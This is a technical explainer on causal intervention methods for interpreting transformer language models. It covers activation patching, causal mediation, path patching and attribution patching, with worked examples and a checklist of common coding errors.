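# Causal interventions on the residual stream of language models: activation patching, causal abstraction and steering, and how far to trust them

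## The residual stream and the claims an intervention can test

An activation intervention is an experiment on a language model's internal state. A researcher runs the model on a text, changes some of the numbers it computes along the way, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures the effect on the output. The weights stay the same. Researchers use these experiments to find where in the network a computation takes place, to test whether the model follows a proposed algorithm, and to alter what it writes. An intervention takes a few lines of code and almost always has some effect, but it is harder to work out which claim about the model that effect supports. This requires understanding fairly exactly how the model's state passes from one step to the next.

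### From tokens to a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and different models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. We will use the paper's demonstration prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a trained model continues with "Paris". For simplicity, we will treat the prompt as five tokens, one per word.

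The model begins by looking up a learned vector, the embedding, for each token. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position; many newer models bring position in during the attention step instead. The result is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Write h(l, i) for the stream at position i after layer l, so that h(0, 3) is the embedding of "Tower". Each layer then adds two vectors to it:

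h(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + a(l, i) + m(l, i)

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write the update this way in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The vector a is the output of the layer's attention and m is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the state at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position up to and including i, divides by the square root of the head's width, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. Later positions get no weight, a restriction known as causal masking. The head then averages the values using those weights and multiplies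 the average by a fourth matrix to return it to the width of the stream. If a head at "in" puts a weight of 0.7 on "Tower", most of what it adds at "in" comes from the state at "Tower".

The MLP works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function and x is the stream after attention has added its output. Some models run attention and the MLP in parallel, and in those models a change to a layer's attention output cannot affect the MLP in the same layer.

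Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the state after layer l equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this view central because it lets researchers talk about one component's contribution to the total. However, each block normalizes the stream before using it, roughly by dividing it by its own length. For a fixed input this is just a rescaling, and most papers leave it out of their equations. It matters more for interventions than for description, because an intervention can change the length. If a perpendicular vector of length 10 is added to a state of length 10, the new length is about 14.1, so the original state enters the next block at 71 percent of its former size. Part of the effect of a large edit can therefore come from shrinking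 everything else in the stream.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the state at the final position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by the sum of their exponentials gives probabilities. If "Paris" has a logit of 15 and "Rome" one of 11, the logit difference is 4, which makes "Paris" e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as "Rome", whatever the other tokens' logits are. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the model appends the token to the text and runs again.

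### What a change can reach

The equation and the masking rule together determine which later states an intervention can affect. Suppose the model has 24 layers and an experimenter changes h(10, 3), the state at "Tower" after layer 10. Addition carries the change forward into h(11, 3) and the states above it at the same position. In layer 11, the heads at "is" and "in" use a key and a value computed from h(10, 3), so the change can also spread to h(11, 4) and h(11, 5), and from there to later layers. The intervention can therefore affect 42 later states, at three positions in each of 14 layers. The states at "The" and "Eiffel" cannot change at any layer, and neither can h(10, 4) or h(10, 5).

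Two edge cases are useful for checking code. Changing h(24, 3) must leave the prediction after "in" unchanged, because no layer follows that could carry the change to that position. If the prediction changes, the code has a bug. Replacing h(24, 5) with the final state from another prompt must reproduce that prompt's prediction exactly, because the model computes its logits only from that vector. Since this result is guaranteed, it is not a discovery, and Meng and colleagues accordingly call strong effects just before the prediction unsurprising.

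During generation, an edit can also affect later tokens through stored keys and values. When the model moves on to position 6, most software keeps the keys and values for the first five positions in memory instead of recomputing them. After the edit to h(10, 3), the stored keys and values at "Tower" in layers 11 to 24 carry the change, and those at "is" and "in" carry whatever spread to them, so a single edit made while the model processed the prompt continues to affect every token it writes afterwards. If the software instead recomputes the whole text at each step without repeating the edit, the edit affects later text only through the tokens already chosen. Two implementations of what looks like the same intervention can therefore produce different text. No layer computes keys or values from h(24, 5), so an edit there can influence later text only by changing which token comes out at position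 6.

### Observing and intervening

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. If a probe can predict the city from the state at "Tower", the state contains that information, but the model may not use it to answer, since no later layer may use it. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by intervening on the state and observing the output.

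Probes and interventions can give very different answers, as an early study shows. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, trained BERT, an older transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word (such as "flowers" for "plants"). A simple algorithm solves the task by working out which word is more general, then reversing the verdict if the sentence contains "not". The researchers looked for the relation between the two words at 36 places in the network. Probes recovered it with high accuracy at 34 of them, which is very little evidence of where BERT uses it. The researchers then chose the most promising place and swapped the vector there between runs for every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps. Within four subsets, of 98, 63, 47 and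 37 examples, BERT's answers matched the algorithm's predictions after every swap. These subsets are far larger than chance would produce, though they cover only a small part of the dataset. The search for subsets was greedy, so it may have missed larger ones, and BERT may keep the relation in different places for different inputs.

This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* defines it as the output for a base input when the chosen variables are set to the values they would have for a source input. The earlier *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used agreement between swaps in a network and swaps in an algorithm to test whether the network implements the algorithm.

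The other root is causal mediation analysis. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The natural indirect effect is the change in outcome if patients don't take the drug but do take the aspirin they would have taken with it. The natural direct effect is the change if they take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The two need not add up to the total effect. If a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the two together cure the disease but neither helps alone, the total effect is a full recovery, while the direct and indirect effects are both zero. For the same reason, the shares of an effect credited to different parts of a network can fail to sum to 100 percent.

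Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied causal mediation analysis to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as the mediators. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. A neuron's indirect effect is the change in this ratio when the prompt keeps "nurse" but the neuron is set to the value it had under "man". In a related test on pronouns in the smallest standard GPT-2, intervening on 10 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

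Vig and colleagues point out that networks avoid the main difficulty of clinical trials, because a researcher can run the same input under any intervention, while no patient can both take and not take a drug. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, arguing that claims about what a model would have done on a given prompt remain largely unverifiable. These views can both be right because they can apply to different questions. One run is enough to show what happens when a vector is set to a particular value. But to learn what the model would have written had it represented the tower as being in Rome, a researcher also needs to know which change to the vector corresponds to that, which the run doesn't show.

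### Four operations

Nearly every experiment on the stream uses one of four edits. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of any of them as the value of a scalar output F, such as a logit, after the edit minus its value in the unedited run.

To see how the edits differ, imagine a stream only two numbers wide, in which the first number stands for "Paris rather than Rome" and the second for everything else. The current state is h = (3, 4), and another prompt produces h′ = (−2, 5) at the same place. One attention head contributed c = (2, 1) to h, and its average contribution over many prompts is (0.5, 1). The unit direction d is (1, 0).

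| Operation | New state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the state | h′ | (−2, 5) |
| Ablate the head, using zero | h − c | (1, 3) |
| Ablate the head, using its average | h − c + average of c | (1.5, 4) |
| Add a vector, here −4 times d | h + αd | (−1, 4) |
| Remove the component along d | h − (h·d)d | (0, 4) |

Replacement, the edit behind activation patching, carries over everything that differs between the two prompts, which here includes the second number. Addition, the edit behind steering vectors, moves every state by the same amount. Here, a state at (10, 4) would move to (6, 4), still well on the Paris side. Removal sets every state's component along the direction to zero, which is not necessarily neutral. If the first number averages 1.5 on ordinary prompts, zero is on the Rome side of the average. Zeroing a head may have the same problem, which is a reason to substitute its average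 or its value on another input.

A variant of addition moves a probe's output to a chosen value. If a linear probe computes w·h + b from the state h, adding (t/‖w‖²)w to h raises the output by exactly t. With w = (3, 4) and t = 5, the vector to add is (0.6, 0.8). *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on a model that controls a robot arm.

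### Six claims

Papers use words such as "represents", "encodes" and "controls" so loosely that any of them can describe the same experiment. Six narrower claims cover most of what these experiments try to show.

| Claim about a state | Definition | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe of a stated kind predicts a property from the state on new inputs, and beats the same kind of probe trained on scrambled labels | Train and test the probe; no intervention |
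| Causally sensitive | Some change to the state changes the readout | Edit the state and compare with the untouched run |
| Sufficient to restore | In a corrupted run, the clean value of this state alone brings back a stated share of the readout | Patch clean into corrupted (denoising) |
| Necessary to maintain | In a clean run, taking away the clean value of this state removes a stated share of the readout | Patch corrupted into clean (noising), or ablate |
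| Mediating | A named change of input changes the state, and this change in the state, carried alone into the original run, moves the readout as the named property predicts | Patch in both directions, with donor prompts that share the property and donors that do not |
| Controlling free generation | An edit to the state brings about a chosen behavior in text the model writes itself, reliably and without damage to other abilities | Generate text on many new prompts with and without the edit; score the text and unrelated tasks |

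The claims are listed roughly from weak to strong, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, control does not imply mediation, because an added vector could make a model write "Rome" through a mechanism it never uses on ordinary prompts.

For the Eiffel Tower, take the state at the last token of the landmark's name after layer 10. The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the readout is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Let it be +4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted one. (These numbers and the patched values below are invented.)

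To show that the city is decodable, an experimenter trains a linear probe on a few hundred landmarks and tests it on others, the Eiffel Tower among them. Joshi and colleagues work through the parallel case of refusal, a model's declining of a harmful request: a successful probe licenses the statement that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. Even the modest statement needs care about which part of the input the probe depends on. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a probe that tracked a robot's progress through its task with an R² of 0.95, close to perfect. When they changed the object named in the instruction, the probe's output hardly moved, so it was probably going by the camera images alone. (Nor did pushing the state along the probe's direction steer the robot.)

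Causal sensitivity is a weak requirement, because almost any foreign vector placed at "Tower" will shift the readout, say from +4 to +2.5. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) measured how much of such a shift can be generic. The experiment planted a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong answer, then looked for the direction that encodes which answer the expert named. In the strongest case, editing along that direction had a clearly larger effect than editing along a random direction of matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Only the remainder is evidence about the expert's answer, and a comparison with the random direction alone would not have shown this.

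To test sufficiency, we run the Colosseum prompt with the Eiffel Tower's state patched in. If the readout rises from −3 to +2.6, the state has restored 5.6 of the 7 points between the two runs, or 80 percent. Real figures are often lower. When Meng and colleagues obscured the subject in 1,000 factual statements, GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer fell by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points at the best layer. A state is only ever sufficient given the rest of the run. Here the patched state supplies the landmark, but the words "is in" are still needed to specify that the answer is a location.

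Testing necessity requires the opposite patch, which puts the Colosseum's state into the Eiffel Tower prompt. A fall from +4 to −1 removes 5 of the 7 points. The two tests can give opposite results. If the model holds the city in two places and either is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but removing one has no effect. If both are required, removing one destroys the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

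Mediation analysis uses the same two runs. The total effect of changing the landmark is −7, and the indirect effect through the state is −5. The direct effect, with the state held at its Eiffel Tower value while the prompt changes, is 2.6 − 4 = −1.4. The direct and indirect effects sum to −6.4 rather than −7, so they interact. The claim "the state carries the city" also specifies what information the state carries. It predicts that a patch from "The Louvre is in" will leave "Paris" about where it was, and that a patch from "The Brandenburg Gate is in" will raise "Berlin". If the Louvre's state lowers the readout as much as the Colosseum's does, the experiment has measured the disturbance from inserting a foreign state, not an effect of the city.

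Everything so far concerns a probe's output or the scores of two tokens at one position, whereas a claim of control is about the text the model writes. An edit that lowers the readout from +4 to +0.5 has a large effect by any of the measures above, but with greedy decoding the model still writes "Paris". Even if the next word were "Rome", the sentence might go on to mention the Seine. To claim control, an experimenter has to show that the model places the tower in Rome throughout a paragraph, for phrasings not used to choose the edit. The experimenter also has to show that the model still places Big Ben in London and writes sentences as well as it did before.

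## How to run an activation patching experiment

Activation patching can test three of the six claims: sufficiency, necessity and mediation. The procedure needs only three runs of the model, but the choices around those runs are difficult, because two careful experimenters who choose differently can identify different parts of the network as responsible for a behavior.

### Three runs and a score

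Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, built a set of factual prompts in matched pairs. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", which have the same number of tokens in GPT-2. To find states that carry the city, an experimenter makes three runs:

1. Clean run: run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activations of interest.
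2. Corrupted run: run it on the Kinkakuji prompt and record the output.
3. Patched run: run the Kinkakuji prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the output.

The third run has to be repeated for every activation under test. The readout here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Kyoto". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The usual score divides the movement by the gap:

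(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean value. Scores can fall outside this range, as the book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because a patch can overshoot or push the wrong way. A small denominator has the same effect. If the model barely separates the two prompts, with readouts of 0.4 and 0.1, a stray shift of 0.3 earns a perfect score. It is therefore sensible to drop pairs on which the model gets either answer wrong, and to average the numerator and the denominator over all pairs before dividing. (Dropping pairs also narrows the claim to prompts the model can handle.)

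### The prompt pair

Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model processes the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where it represents the language of the prompt. A pair of prompts that differs in "city of" and "country of" finds the components that select which attribute to recall. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss the components that establish that the answer is a country, even if they are essential, because both prompts have a country as the answer.

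Much of the method grew up around one task, indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The model preferred the right name to the other one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 examples, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. Heimersheim and Nanda use a version that begins "John and Mary" and list several ways to corrupt it:

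| Names in the corrupted prompt (clean: John, Mary, John) | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | John | The answer's name and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | The answer's name; it still comes second |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob | The names; the pattern is the same |
| John, Mary, Alice | None | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | Everything specific to the task |

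A good set of corruptions can distinguish between two parts of a prompt that affect the answer in the same way. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses the prompt "The number of a's in apple is". One corruption changes the word to "ada" and another changes the letter to "p". Both change the right answer from 1 to 2. A component that responds to the first change but not the second must carry information about the word, which we couldn't learn from the output alone.

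Copying activations position by position requires prompts with the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from damaged prompts, therefore limited its patching to replaced words and misspellings, leaving out deletions and inserted distractors, and discarded any remaining pair whose token counts differed. Even in prompts of equal length, tokens at the same position can play different roles. For example, one name may be recognizable from its second token and another only from its fourth.

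Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow variations while exploring, since these show what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit (a set of components that together produce the behavior), they advise a wide distribution that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The experimenter then corrupts all the components outside the circuit at once and checks that the model still produces the behavior.

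### The site and the sweep

A patch can replace a whole residual state, the output of an attention or MLP block, the output of one head, or a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream and moving to finer sites later. A high score for the residual state h(l, i) means that the information has arrived at position i by layer l, while a high score for the MLP output m(l, i) means that this layer contributed to it.

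The experimenter usually patches each layer and position in turn and plots the scores as a grid. For a 24-layer model and a ten-token prompt, this takes 240 patched runs per pair, or 48,000 for 200 pairs. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* saved time by patching only every fifth layer and the second-to-last layer.

Some of the grid follows from the setup alone. If the prompts differ in a single token, patching that token's embedding makes the whole input clean, so the score is exactly 1. Patching the embedding at the last position gives a score of 0, because the last token is the same in both prompts. Patching the final state at the last position gives a score of 1 by construction. Any model that solves the task will therefore show high scores that begin at the changed token and end at the last position. The experiment is useful for finding the layers at which the information moves and the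 positions it passes through on the way.

A control patch tests little if the two states it swaps are nearly the same. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies why language models that take audio make little use of tone of voice. Its main experiment patches the answer position at a late layer, and its null control patches the same position at layer 1. The control had almost no effect, which the paper takes as evidence that the late-layer effect doesn't come from just swapping any two states. But if both inputs end in the same token, their layer 1 states at that position are nearly identical, so swapping them could have little effect. A stricter control would patch the same late layer with a state from another prompt that has the same answer, or with an unrelated state, as *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends.

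### Denoising and noising

The three runs above are an example of denoising, which inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the behavior returns, the patch was sufficient to restore it, because everything that does not depend on the patched activation stayed corrupted. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the behavior breaks, the original activation was necessary to maintain it, because only that activation and whatever depends on it changed.

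Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show how much the results can differ. In both, components A and B feed a third component, C, which produces the output. In the AND circuit, C needs correct inputs from both A and B, while in the OR circuit a correct input from either is enough. The corrupted prompt makes both inputs wrong.

| Patch | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A alone | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Restores the behavior |
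| Noise A alone | Breaks the behavior | No effect, because B is still clean |
| Denoise A and B together | Restores the behavior | Restores the behavior |
| Noise A and B together | Breaks the behavior | Breaks the behavior |

A denoising sweep that patches one component at a time finds only C in the AND circuit, and a noising sweep finds only C in the OR circuit. In a transformer, a head that depends on an earlier head's output can act like an AND gate. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, act like an OR gate. If single patches find nothing, patching suspected components together can still reveal them.

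In the same paper's "Nobel Peace Prize" example, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both embeddings are necessary. Denoising one site at a time finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but leaves a random word in place of "Peace".

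The neuron is sufficient because its clean value already reflects the clean version of everything before it. A successful denoising patch at a late site is therefore no evidence that earlier components are irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of sites through which all the needed information passes. Changing only the corrupted prompt can also move the score for the same patch from 0 to 1. If the corrupted prompt keeps "Peace" and replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head is enough, because the neuron's other input is already in place.

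When each prompt has its own answer, either one can be called "clean" and the other "corrupted". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of short-term and long-term choices in the model Qwen3-4B, denoised 160 prompt pairs in both directions. It notes that this gives the same results as denoising and noising in one direction. For example, suppose that inserting the Kinkakuji activation into the Eiffel Tower run lowers the readout from 4 to 1. Treated as noising, the patch has removed 3 of the 6 points between the two runs. If the Kinkakuji prompt is called clean instead, and the readout is "Kyoto" minus "Paris", the same patch raises the readout from −4 to −1. Full recovery would be 2, so the patch has restored 3 of the 6 points. "Necessary for Paris" and "sufficient for Kyoto" are therefore two descriptions of the same measurement. The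 equivalence fails if the corrupted prompt consists of random words or noise, because it then has no behavior of its own to restore.

### How much the choices matter

In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues create the corrupted run by adding Gaussian noise to the subject's token embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the subject with another real one, using 145 pairs of facts. GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49 percent on these prompts. For the patch, they restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at the subject's last token.

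The scores peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. For every window size they tried, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise. Noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks, though. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peaks, by up to 4 times, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

The choice of corruption also changed which heads the experiment detected. On the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in 500 prompts and patched each head of GPT-2 small in turn. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

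| Corruption | Readout | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

The oddest entry is head 0.10, which Wang and colleagues found helps by signaling that a name has occurred before, yet under noise it appears to hurt. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into off-distribution states. Their evidence involves three "name mover" heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which Wang and colleagues identified as copying the answer to the end of the sentence. On clean prompts, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. Under noise, they split their attention between the two names,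 at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda also restored the heads that normally direct the name movers away from the repeated name, which brought the score to 1.04 under replacement but only 0.49 under noise. They call the evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer real prompts.

None of the four combinations in the table finds all three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the two names in the first clause and kept the later one, patching scored by logit difference found all three, plus the two heads that hurt performance. It found no other heads, so the ones that direct the name movers' attention no longer appeared in the results. An experimenter who tried only one of these corruptions would have reported a plausible but incomplete circuit.

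The table also shows that measuring effects by probability misses head 11.10 under replacement. In the corrupted run, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head counted as harmful only if it lowered the probability by at least 0.027, and head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022. Probability also exaggerates effects when two answers are nearly tied. With two candidate answers, adding 2 to a logit difference of −5 raises the probability from 0.7 to 4.7 percent, while adding 2 to a difference of −1 raises it from 27 to 73 percent. The choice of measure can therefore change where a fact seems to be stored. On the factual prompts with replacement, the effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

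Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, who also describe its main flaw. The corrupted run strongly favors the wrong answer, so a patch that only disrupts the prediction will raise the score. In the earlier example, a patch that left "Paris" and "Kyoto" equally unlikely would have a logit difference of 0 and a score of 2/6, or 0.33, without restoring any information about Paris. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow if-then rules in a prompt, guards against this by counting a patch as changing the answer only if the two answers together keep at least 30 percent of the probability. A simpler precaution is to report each answer's log-probability next to the difference, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* does.

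Accuracy is the most important readout for confirming a circuit, but it is a poor guide in exploration because a component gets full credit if patching it flips the answer and none otherwise. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the whole output distribution is from the clean one, so it picks up both helpful and harmful components, as well as changes unrelated to the task. Computing a readout takes almost no compute compared with running the model, so there is little reason to record only one.

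Last, Zhang and Nanda compare restoring several adjacent MLP layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done, with restoring each layer alone. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of joint patching was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, and the single-layer scores had only a weak peak. The layers in a window may have a joint effect that none has alone, or the window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, the result applies to the whole window, and nothing definite follows about the layer at its center. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first.

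Recent practice mostly follows these recommendations. *Test, then Route* and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* patch between real prompts and normalize the logit difference. Researchers still use noise when no natural replacement is available. For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses it to corrupt a trigger sequence that makes a model switch from English to French. Experiments that use noise should vary its level, because Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer by itself. Zhang and Nanda's own experiments covered only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

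### Patching a single path

Patching a head affects everything downstream of it. Path patching limits the change to one connection, for example from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method, do this in two passes over the original prompt. In the first pass, head 8.6 takes its output from the other prompt, all other heads keep their original outputs, and the MLPs recompute. The experimenter saves the resulting query of head 9.9. The second pass inserts only this saved query and lets everything after it run normally. The change can therefore reach head 9.9 directly or through MLPs, but not through any other head.

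*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalizes the method to any set of paths. Its small example network has two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. The state after the first layer is A = x + f₀(x), and the output is A + f₁(A). Suppose f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(A) = A², with an original input of 1 and an alternative input of 0. On the original input, A = 3 and the output is 3 + 9 = 12.

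- Corrupting f₀ everywhere gives 1 + 1 = 2, a drop of 10.
- Corrupting only what f₁ receives from f₀ gives 3 + 1 = 4, a drop of 8.
- Corrupting only f₀'s direct contribution to the output gives 1 + 9 = 10, a drop of 2.

Ordinary patching would measure the total effect of 10, but not how it divides between paths. Heimersheim and Nanda note that path patching can distinguish a component that acts only through a second one from a component that acts directly, with the second only amplifying its effect.

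Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also use paths to score a whole explanation. The researcher lists the paths thought to matter and feeds the alternative input to all the others. If the list is complete, the output should not change. The "proportion explained" is one minus the ratio of the average change to the average change under a baseline hypothesis that the components in question do not matter. They tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated text (after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the next token should be "athan"). In a two-layer model without MLPs, the simplest version of the account explained 28.2 percent. Adding some paths through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6 percent, which still left more than half of the behavior unexplained, although the account had looked right from the attention patterns.

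### Attribution patching

Every exact patch costs a run. For neurons this soon becomes impossible: on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron sites, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch on a prompt pair from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the readout changes with each number in an activation. For denoising, the estimate is

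(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient in the corrupted run

If a head's output is (1, 2) in the corrupted run and (3, 1) in the clean run, and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.

Attribution patching is a first-order estimate. It assumes that the readout changes linearly, with the slope it has in the corrupted run, so it fails when the slope changes along the way. For example, an attention weight might depend on a score through a sigmoid curve. At a score of −6, the weight is 0.0025 and the curve is almost flat. If the patch raises the score to 2, the weight becomes 0.88, but the linear estimate is an increase of only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues found many important queries and keys that attribution patching missed for this reason. Their remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and approximate only what comes after.

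They also describe how cancellation can hide a component's effect. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +3 and an indirect effect of −2.5, for a true total of 0.5. If the size of the indirect effect is overestimated by 20 percent, the estimated total is zero. Such misses are more harmful than false alarms because researchers usually check the highest-ranked sites with exact patches, which exposes false alarms but leaves sites with estimates near zero unchecked.

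Attribution patching works badly on whole residual states, largely because of normalization. Suppose the state just before the final normalization has two numbers, where the first raises the score for "Kyoto" and the second raises the score for "Paris". The readout is the second number minus the first, divided by the state's length. The corrupted state is (10, 0), with a readout of −1, and the clean state is (0, 10), with a readout of +1, so the true effect of the patch is 2. In the corrupted state, however, small changes to the first number have no effect after normalization, so the gradient is (0, 0.1). The dot product of this gradient with the change in the state, (−10, 10), gives an estimate of 1, half the true effect. If the code treats the length as a constant, the gradient becomes (−0.1, 0.1) and the estimate is exactly 2. Kramár and colleagues report that Nanda recommends the constant-length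 version, and they expect it to help with residual states, but they did not test this. It cannot remove the errors added by nonlinear steps in later layers. For layers and residual states, Kramár and colleagues suggest exact patching, which is usually practical because there are few such sites.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors for heads by comparing estimates with exact patches in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average error on the five most important components was 20 percent of the range of true effects on the indirect-object task and 53 percent on factual recall. Adding a second-order term, which accounts for the curvature of the readout along the patch, and applying it in five steps reduced the error to 3.5 percent on the indirect-object task but only to 49 percent on factual recall, so the correction's usefulness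 depends on the task.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and they found that correcting MLP neurons for their own local curvature made the estimates worse. This is consistent with Kramár and colleagues' fix, which applies to queries and keys, where a strong nonlinearity follows immediately. Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, and its score of 1.32 was far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of its warnings were correct.

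*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a few sites exactly, uses the results to learn how the attribution patching estimates err, and corrects the estimates for the remaining sites. Sometimes exact patching is the better choice. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies why models make mistakes with balanced parentheses, tried an attribution method for connections. The resulting circuits did not reproduce the model's behavior well, so it returned to exact patching.

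### Errors that imitate results

A bug in patching code seldom causes a crash. More often it produces a plausible grid of scores.

| Error or guaranteed outcome | What it looks like | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The code saves the state after one layer and inserts it after another | Effects at many sites, because the patch also skips or repeats a layer's work | Patch a run with its own saved states; nothing may change |
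| Padding or a start token shifts the positions | Weak effects, or a strong one next to the true position | Print the token at the patched index in both prompts |
| The answer token is wrong, for example "Paris" without its leading space | Small, erratic logit differences | Confirm that the clean run's top token is the answer |
| An earlier patch is still active | A corrupted run that already looks partly restored | Repeat the unpatched runs at the end and compare |
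| The patch covers the last layer at the answer position | Perfect recovery | None needed; leave this site out of any ranking |
| The patch covers every position in one layer | Perfect recovery | Use it as a test of the code |

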